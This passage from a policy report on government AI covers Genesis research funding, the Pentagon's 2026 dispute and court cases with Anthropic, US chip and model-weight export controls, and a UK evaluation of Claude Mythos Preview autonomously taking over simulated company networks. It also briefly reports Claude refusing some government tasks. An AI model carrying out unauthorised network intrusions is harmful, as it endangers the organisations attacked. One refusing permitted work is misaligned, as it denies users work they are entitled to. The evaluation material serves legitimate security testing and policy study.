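The government usually subsidises researchers, and under Genesis the teams typically keep ownership of their inventions while the government gets the right to use them. Companies are also subsidising the government. They have promised $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help, half as much as all the federal agencies together. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) names Microsoft, Google, AMD, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia as partners. If the contributions are valued at list prices, they cost the companies less than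 $2.5 billion. In return, the companies get to work with the laboratories' scientists and may win future customers. The laboratories risk reorganising their work around free access and then having to pay whatever the companies ask when it ends.

Regulation costs the Treasury very little and can cover all of the companies' data centres, so it becomes more attractive as private spending grows. A government can require companies to protect their model weights or test their models before release, but it cannot use a rule to start classified research that nobody is doing.

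### Where public money adds something

The case for public funding is strongest for classified work. A company can sell a better warhead simulation only to its own government, and it cannot train a model on weapons data it isn't allowed to see. Private firms also have little reason to spend heavily on finding out which new weapons AI could help a rival invent. The AI Factory that Generous and colleagues propose would look for weapons the United States might want and warn officials what terrorists or other states might soon be able to do with a new model. The same search could serve both purposes, but a warning is useful only if it comes before similar models are widely available. The results would also need close protection, since terrorists or other states would want to steal a list of new ways to attack a country.

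Firms will probably spend too little on protection against theft as well. Suppose better security costs a company $1 billion and cuts the chance that someone steals its best model by 10 percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $4 billion, the improvement is worth only $400 million to it, which is less than it costs. But if a theft would also cost the country $7 billion a year in lost denial value for two years, the improvement is worth another $1.4 billion to the country. A subsidy of just over $600 million would persuade the company to act. A legal requirement would also work, at no cost to taxpayers, though a young company might struggle to pay for the security.

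Test facilities and data are useful to many firms, so each firm would rather someone else paid for them. They also address the main weakness of AI in physical engineering, which is that designs take so long to check. A new test range or robotic laboratory may therefore become more valuable as models improve. AlphaFold is a good precedent for public investment in data. Google DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures that scientists had built up over decades. The National Science Foundation is now spending $100 million on datasets that it hopes will serve a similar purpose.

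The case for public funding is weaker for things that companies already want to build. General-purpose models and coding agents need no federal grants. One of the October awards went to Commonwealth Fusion Systems for a digital twin of its fusion device, SPARC. The company already has a commercial reason to build the twin, so the public gains mainly if the grant makes it do so sooner or share what it learns. The microchips for extreme cold and radiation are a better use of the money, because few customers need them and several of those are government agencies.

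The department could find out how much its grants add by comparing applicants that narrowly won funding with those that narrowly missed it, as Ganguli did for Soros's grants. Genesis received about 5,000 proposals and made 297 awards, so it must have turned down many projects nearly as good as the ones it funded. If the rejected teams do much the same work with private money over the next few years, the grants will have paid for research that would have happened anyway.

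## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

When a government buys access to a frontier model, the supplier gets a say in how the government uses it. In early 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had a dispute with Anthropic over two limits on the use of Anthropic's Claude models. The Pentagon threatened both to force Anthropic to supply Claude and to ban it, and then carried out the ban.

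### From the first contracts to "all lawful uses"

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI agents for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic's contract ran for two years. At $250,000 per engineer per year, the full $200 million would have paid for 400 human engineers over that time, a small number for a department with about three million people.

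American intelligence and defence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had obtained a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Its terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

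In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its new platform for giving staff access to commercial models. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy for an "AI-first" force. The strategy required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have meant breaking a published policy.

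Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks for the Pentagon. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### Two threats in one meeting

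Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

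Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act.

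The formal designation followed on 3 March, based on a four-page risk assessment by Michael. On 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. The courts reached opposite conclusions.

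| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Threat the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | Someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling on the designation | Illegal (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |
| Why Hegseth acted, according to the court | Anthropic's public criticism | Failed contract talks |

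Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. But Claude runs on the Pentagon's or its contractors' systems as a fixed file, which Anthropic cannot change, switch off or observe. The government dropped Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found no evidence that Anthropic planned to do so, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

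The appeals court in Washington thought that training Claude and being able to supply altered updates was enough to make Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court also cited tasks that Claude had refused. In one case, a health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The law firm criticises the ruling because many contractors could manipulate what they sell. Every company that trains its own models could supply altered updates, so that ability alone cannot explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

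On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the same court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December, and the Washington designation remained in force.

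### How much the Pentagon uses AI, and for what

According to Military Times, Michael said in early June 2026 that monthly AI users had risen from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in six months. By July, GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). That is more than half of its intended users, though some may have tried it only once.

These figures show that the Pentagon has come to rely on commercial AI, but they give little indication of how much it relies on Anthropic. GenAI.mil started with Google's Gemini and later added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, but it never included Claude.

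The Pentagon depended on Claude mainly in its classified systems, including Palantir's Maven, which analyses intelligence and helps commanders choose targets. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael admitted the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" and called this a mistake. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that US forces used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed. By 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models and expected to finish that month, about seven months after Hegseth's announcement and slightly later than planned.

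The user counts don't separate engineering from office work, but most of the use on GenAI.mil appears to be office work. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon introduced its version of ChatGPT for documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration, and that staff can use it to fill in travel forms. An official complained in September about being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil and about its lack of an API, the connection that lets other programs use a model. The platform reportedly has over 100,000 custom agents, but these are probably closer to chat assistants with saved instructions than to agents that write and test software for hours.

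The same official pays for Claude at home and claims to finish in 20 minutes work that would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed those systems rather than the government's choice of model. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that the Pentagon could gain more by letting its staff use models fully than by finding a slightly better one, as Ding's argument about the spread of technology would predict.

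Office work can also delay engineering. New software needs an "authority to operate", which can take up to two years, and the Pentagon is testing AI agents that write the compliance documents. If a program takes 12 months to build and 24 to approve, building it ten times faster cuts the total from 36 months to about 25, while halving the approval time instead cuts it to 24.

Some uses of Claude were closer to weapons engineering. After Trump's order, the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models, according to the district court. It is unclear how much of that work was engineering.

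### What the two threats reveal about value

Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential to national security, while his threatened designation implied that the armed forces could and should do without it. The Pentagon's later actions give some support to both views.

Claude was hard to do without at first, since the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove it, used it in a war and kept negotiating for more. But it was also replaceable. Michael says Maven's users prefer newer versions of ChatGPT and find Grok much faster. Although he has an obvious reason to say so, the Pentagon did move most of its classified work off Claude within about six months, in the same year as the war.

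An essential product can become replaceable within months. Suppose a ministry gets $50 million worth of work a month from one model and can move that work to a substitute at a steady pace over six months. Losing the model overnight would cost the ministry $150 million in work left undone during the move, half the six-month total. With six months' notice, it would pay only for the move. Once the work has moved, the first model is worth only what it does better than its substitutes.

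It is harder to believe that the Pentagon thought Anthropic would sabotage it. If the danger lay in future updates, the Pentagon could reasonably keep using the installed version, but it had little reason to seek a new contract the day after the designation, because that contract would presumably have brought new versions of Claude.

The threats make most sense as bargaining, since both gave Anthropic more to lose by refusing. Anthropic estimated that exclusion under the full set of bans would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the most it could have earned from its Pentagon contract, but it still refused. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that in November it raised $81.3 billion, about 400 times the contract's ceiling, by selling shares to the public. A government has limited power over a supplier that can raise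 so much money elsewhere.

The government returned to Anthropic for security engineering. In April the company offered the government Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. News reports in the court record indicated that the National Security Agency had begun using it. Michael, who was still defending the designation, called Mythos "a separate national security moment". Two months later the government banned the export of Mythos. Other companies' models could take over Claude's work in Maven, but officials apparently saw no equal substitute for Mythos.

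### Who should set the terms

The Pentagon's best argument is that Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may do, and voters can remove the officials who give the orders, but nobody elected Anthropic. Commanders also need to know before an operation that their software will work. Michael claims that Anthropic offered to consider exceptions to its limits if officials called it in real time, which would be of little use during a missile attack.

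In the Washington ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon reduces this risk by testing each new version before using it, but no test can cover every situation in a war. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical software keeping control over lawful military uses.

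Anthropic's best argument on weapons is that it knows how its models fail, and that a model can be too unreliable for a task even when the order is lawful. An aircraft maker similarly tells an air force how much weight a wing can carry. The Pentagon could check Anthropic's argument with its own tests, and the argument would weaken if models became more reliable.

The argument about surveillance, by contrast, would get stronger as models improved. An agency used to need an analyst to read each person's messages and piece together their movements, so it could watch only a small part of the population, whatever the law allowed. AI that can do this work cheaply removes that limit. Congress is the right body to set a new limit, but in the meantime a company does not have to sell its AI for mass surveillance.

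These arguments conflict less than they appear to in the lawsuits. The Pentagon can insist on its terms, Anthropic can refuse them, and the Pentagon can buy from someone else. In March, Judge Lin wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. The need for dependable software is a good reason for the Pentagon to stop using Claude, but it does not justify Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from using it for business unrelated to the military.

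Michael replies that the Pentagon's suppliers are weapons developers. On CNBC in November, he said that Anthropic's terms forbid "weapons development" and battlefield management. If they do, a contractor's engineers could not use Claude to design a missile, and the Pentagon would lose expert labour where it may need it most. However, the district court found that the company had insisted on only two limits in the talks, and neither would obviously prevent an engineer from designing a missile that people aim and fire.

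### Relying on labour that someone else owns

The Pentagon was in a fairly strong position because it had Claude on systems that Anthropic could not access. If it had used Claude through an ordinary subscription, Anthropic could have cut it off in minutes. But installed models soon fall behind. At the pace METR reported in January 2026, time horizons double about every 90 days, so a model left unchanged for 180 days could handle tasks only about a quarter as long as the newest models could. A government can keep using an installed model during a dispute, but it still depends on a supplier for newer ones.

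Michael's solution is to buy from several companies. This works only if the alternatives are ready before a dispute starts, and Anthropic's clearance alone took 18 months. It also requires other companies to have models of similar quality, and none seemed to be available to the government when it wanted Mythos.

A government can also secure the rights it needs to use an AI system before it comes to depend on that system. The Pentagon published a guide to acquiring rights in AI systems in August 2025, but within five months it was in dispute with Anthropic. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes the Pentagon's strategy as conflicted. The Pentagon could have insisted on the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes before putting it into Maven. If Anthropic had refused, the Pentagon could have chosen another supplier without replacing a working system.

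Punishing a supplier may make others more obedient or less willing to sell to the government. More than 100 of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with worries about the government's actions, and trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment. So far, Google, OpenAI and xAI have continued to supply the Pentagon. They may reconsider if they develop a model that the government cannot replace, because the government would then have the most reason to use the Defense Production Act.

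## Export controls on chips, cloud computing and model weights

The Pentagon could replace Claude because other American companies sold similar models. A rival state can also look for another supplier, steal a model or train its own, so a government that wants to limit the rival's AI labour usually starts with chips. A country needs advanced chips to train a model and to run copies of it, and they are physical objects that few firms can produce. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's.

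Under the assumptions used earlier, an H100-class chip runs about five agents. A rival that stole the weights of the best American model could run 500,000 agents with 100,000 chips, but only 50,000 with 10,000 chips. The model would be equally skilled in both cases, but the smaller fleet would do a tenth of the work, equivalent to between 27,000 and 270,000 expert working days every 24 hours. Training would also be slower with fewer chips. At 40% of capacity, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about a month on 100,000 chips and nearly ten months on 10,000.

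Export controls on chips do much more to keep an advantage over a rival state than to prevent misuse, although governments usually cite both motives. Two servers with eight chips each could run about 80 agents, which may be enough for a criminal gang looking for flaws in hospital software.

### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

The US controls began on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, justified them by China's military modernisation and its policy of "military-civil fusion", which puts civilian technology to military use. Exporters now needed a licence to send China parts for a supercomputer, or any chip that reached two thresholds. One threshold was for exchanging data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. The other was a score of 4,800 for arithmetic, which officials now call total processing performance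 (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations a second × bits in each operation

An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,832.

Because the rule covered only chips that reached the thresholds for both arithmetic speed and connection speed, Nvidia could still sell China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but did arithmetic about as fast as the banned chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by dropping the connection-speed threshold. It covered data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and some less powerful chips with high performance for their size. It also required a licence to sell these chips to companies headquartered in China, even if they operated elsewhere.

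Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. Its TPP is 2,368, or 15% of the H100's, but it reads its memory faster than the H100 does. Memory speed often limits how fast agents run, so the H20 is much better at running models than one would expect from its TPP. A limit on arithmetic alone slows a rival's training more than it reduces the number of agents the rival can run.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

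In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, his administration extended the controls to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, divided countries into three tiers. About twenty close allies could buy chips freely, China and other arms-embargoed countries could buy almost none, and most other countries faced limits.

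A customer in the middle tier could buy 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. Large cloud companies could get general approval to build abroad, subject to caps that the website CustomsMobile reproduces. An approved company could put no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one non-allied country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company with a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in Malaysia, enough to run 350,000 agents.

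The rule also introduced the first US control on model weights, under export-list entry 4E091. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but only if their developers kept the weights private. A company therefore needed a licence to send such weights to a foreign customer, but not to publish them. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that this exemption left most open-source AI uncontrolled.

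The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive", according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, when it also removed 4E091. Because the administration was not enforcing the rule, the June 2026 ban on exporting two Claude models relied on a directive to a single company.

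The older controls on China stayed in force. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that they still needed a licence to supply Chinese companies' foreign branches. Until further notice, genuine data-centre operators could keep using the chips they already had, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

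### Selling the H20 and H200 to China

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The government reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay it 15% of the revenue from those sales. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. Nvidia reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter that ended in April 2025, but only about $50 million for the quarter that ended in October.

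In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) set the terms in January. Officials would consider licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6.5 terabytes a second. Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the volume shipped to American customers. Buyers had to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote use, and an independent laboratory had to test every shipment before it left the United States.

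| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | US policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | Licence required since April 2025 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3.35 | Case by case since January 2026 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 | Case by case since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8.0 | Presumption of refusal |

The volume cap is generous. If Nvidia sold 400,000 H200s to American customers, it could sell 200,000 to China, enough to run about a million agents. In February 2026, however, Nvidia said it had earned no revenue from the small amounts of H200s that the US government had approved for Chinese customers, and did not know whether China would let them in.

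Trump still defends the policy of selling China chips below the most advanced. "Selling the other chips is a good thing", he said in November 2026, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. The sales help fund Nvidia's research and may keep Chinese developers using its software. But each chip also lets Chinese companies run more agents, so the value of the sales to the United States depends on how soon China could make similar chips itself.

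### Renting chips abroad and the Megaspeed investigation

Chinese companies could still rent the best chips that they could not buy. The 2023 rule prohibited unlicensed exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not explicitly mention renting out the chips' computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, as companies there built data centres to serve Chinese customers.

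Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China itself. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Commerce agents and Singapore police then inspected Megaspeed's premises, and the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation.

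Singapore has investigated whether someone falsely declared the destination of servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. Malaysia is conducting its own investigation. Neither government has said how many chips it thinks went missing. Megaspeed told NPR that its business was lawful.

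Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their median estimate was 140,000 chips, enough to run about 700,000 agents. The range is wide because smuggling is covert.

Smuggled chips are a more lasting problem for the United States than rented ones. A foreign data centre can cut off a Chinese customer, and its records may show how much computing power the customer used. Once a smuggled chip is in China, US officials cannot cut off access to it or check how much it is used.

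Megaspeed's case also shows that controls can strain diplomatic relations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict exports to the company. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the government announced a rule to close both routes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen another agency write a BIS rule (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public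 can comment until 19 January 2027.

Its main provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to certain data centres anywhere outside the United States. A supplier needs one if it knows that the data centre provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or any of 21 other arms-embargoed countries, including Russia and Iran. The limit also covers companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places. Twelve million TPP is equivalent to 758 H100s or 334 of the newer B200s.

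The threshold is low enough that the rule can stop a Chinese company from renting a moderately large fleet of agents, as well as from training a frontier model. Under the same assumptions as before, 758 H100s could run about 3,800 agents but would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres to identify their customers and find out whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. Chip suppliers must check these findings. If a data centre cannot or will not give a supplier enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

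The rule also applies when a data centre's customer has no Chinese owner but trains models for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A data centre that buys chips for a permitted customer needs its own licence to rent them later to a Chinese one. A data centre that was already above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

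Companies can still use any amount of computing power for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see online. The companies must file a report with BIS and use that computing power for nothing else. Officials judged that these systems do not pose the same threat.

The second part of the rule requires licences for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even when no Chinese customer is involved. BIS says these countries have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It will consider how well each country enforces its own export controls and works with American investigators.

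American companies building in the five countries need no licence if the supplier files monthly reports. These must name the parties and their ultimate parent companies, and give the destination, the product, its total processing performance and the quantity, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, which will have to wait for a licence. According to Holland & Knight, the United Arab Emirates also faces a licence requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies.

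The third part makes it harder for Chinese companies to design their own advanced chips and have a foreign factory make them. Factories now have fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not meant for a data centre. This also affects designers in some friendly countries, including Israel, unless BIS has approved them individually.

BIS also claims that much of the renting was already illegal. According to the rule's introduction, the 2023 wording covered chips in a foreign data centre if a Chinese company used more than half of the centre's computing power. BIS tells companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the claims about past deployments "contestable". A company accused of breaking the old rule could point out that BIS waited three years to explain it this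 way.

### Gaps and first reactions

The new rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips that stay in the country are not exports, so a Chinese company may still be able to rent chips there. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to remote access.

Splitting an order might also get around the threshold. BIS adds up computing power across data centres only if a network joins them into a single system. If a Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, it would have enough for 35,000 agents. It could not easily train one large model on them, because training needs fast connections between chips, but agents working on separate tasks could run without those connections. If officials notice the pattern, they can tell a supplier that a particular sale needs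 a licence.

China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Global News, *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*). Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule, saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years (VOA, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*).

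*Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore's government is studying the details of the rule, which it says could end the region's data-centre boom. Investors seem to share that fear. On 17 November, shares in two Malaysian companies, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, fell by nearly 20%, and shares in YTL Power, which works with Nvidia, fell by almost 10%, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation as Trump's AI Chip Crackdown*. Malaysia has attracted 385.7 billion ringgit of data-centre investment since 2021. The damage to the country will depend on how much of this investment relies on Chinese customers.

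### Controlling model weights

Chips wear out and become outdated, so restricting new sales gradually reduces what a rival state can do. Published weights keep working, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, notes that developers cannot recall them. Once people in many countries have the file, a licence requirement restrains only those willing to obey it.

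*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work if they act at the right chokepoints. The most obvious is the moment before a model's weights are published, when one company still has the only copies. A government can also require that company to protect its weights from theft, or restrict access to a model the company runs on its own servers. After publication, chips are the main chokepoint left for a rival that wants to run millions of copies, but a terrorist who needs only a few can run them on hardware already widely available.

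Export controls give the United States little power over weights that a Chinese company decides to publish. Restricting chips may make a model harder to train, but it cannot stop the release. A ban on publishing American weights might then lead users to choose Chinese models, as an essay in Just Security warns.

An American ban on publication would also face a constitutional objection. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US appeals court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers the source code of encryption programs. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues that language models have an even stronger claim to protection because they are models of human expression and therefore "pure speech". If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that it has a compelling reason for the ban and that no less restrictive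 rule would work.

One argument against treating model weights as speech is that they serve a different purpose from source code. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that programmers read code to learn each other's ideas, whereas weights are mainly instructions for a machine. Nobody can read billions of numbers and learn what their author thinks. A model's answers are not clearly anyone's speech either. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of ChatGPT naming the best Beatle, an opinion that everyone at OpenAI might reject. But the article accepts that some AI laws could be unconstitutional.

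*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. The objection seems strongest against a ban on publishing weights, since the developer wants to share them with the public. It is weaker against a licence requirement for private weights, because a company that keeps them secret is hardly using them to express an idea.

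Because it is unsettled whether the First Amendment protects model weights, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system from the start. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove there that the law did not protect it. The same procedure for weights would be a small burden on a government with good evidence of danger, but a serious obstacle to a ban that officials had imposed overnight and could not explain in public.

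### What chip controls have cost

Nvidia has published the clearest figures on what the controls cost American companies. It took a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter to April 2025, mostly for H20s and parts that it could no longer sell, and expected to lose $8 billion in sales in the next quarter. In the financial year before the H20 ban, China accounted for about 13% of its revenue, or $17 billion.

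The lasting damage is smaller than these losses suggest. TSMC can make only so many advanced chips, and customers outside China have wanted more than Nvidia could supply. When Nvidia makes fewer chips for China, it can usually use the freed capacity to make chips for other customers. The loss would be much greater if demand outside China fell.

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Crosignani, Han and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and elsewhere, examined how share prices responded to US export controls on Chinese companies. It found that affected American suppliers lost about 2.5% of their market value, or $130 billion in total. The study covers many kinds of technology, so only part of the loss comes from AI chips. The estimate also reflects investors' expectations, which may differ from the profits the companies eventually lost.

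The harm to China is harder to measure, because nobody knows how many chips its companies would have bought without the controls. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers Epoch had identified, and China about 15%. Some of this gap would exist without the controls, since American companies spend far more on data centres. But Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

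If controls account for even a fifth of that gap, they deprive China of computing power equal to 12% of the total in Epoch's data, enough to nearly double its share. China may have lost less engineering work than this suggests, because its companies have had a strong reason to make their models cheaper to run. The controls have also given Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. An essay in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that denying AI to rivals keeps the United States ahead. The controls look more effective when judged by how much they delay China, but their value falls as Chinese chips improve.

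## Claude Mythos and the export ban of June 2026

Chip controls limit how many agents a rival can run, but one good agent may be enough to break into a computer network. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could sometimes take over a simulated company network by itself. Two months later the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two newer Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The ban lasted 18 days, and officials have never fully explained its purpose.

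### What Mythos Preview could do

AISI's test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished it before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

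AISI reported that in May a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to show how much of that increase was real. A model with a steady 45% success rate would quite often score 3 in one set of ten and 6 in the next. Results on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems, are better evidence of improvement. In April Mythos Preview got stuck on that network's ordinary computers and never finished, but the newer version finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

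Some people thought the model was overrated, partly because there were two versions of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that some tests used an early internal version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5 at security work, instead of the much stronger one that Anthropic released to its partners.

An attacker needs only one success. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of working, at least one of ten will work 97% of the time. This assumes that a failed attempt doesn't make later ones harder, as was the case in AISI's tests. The simulated networks were small, had no defenders watching them, and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network. On a well-defended network, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders, who could then block the other nine. AISI therefore says it cannot be sure that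 Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. However, the model's performance was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker who used more tokens would probably do better.

### A weapon and a defence at once

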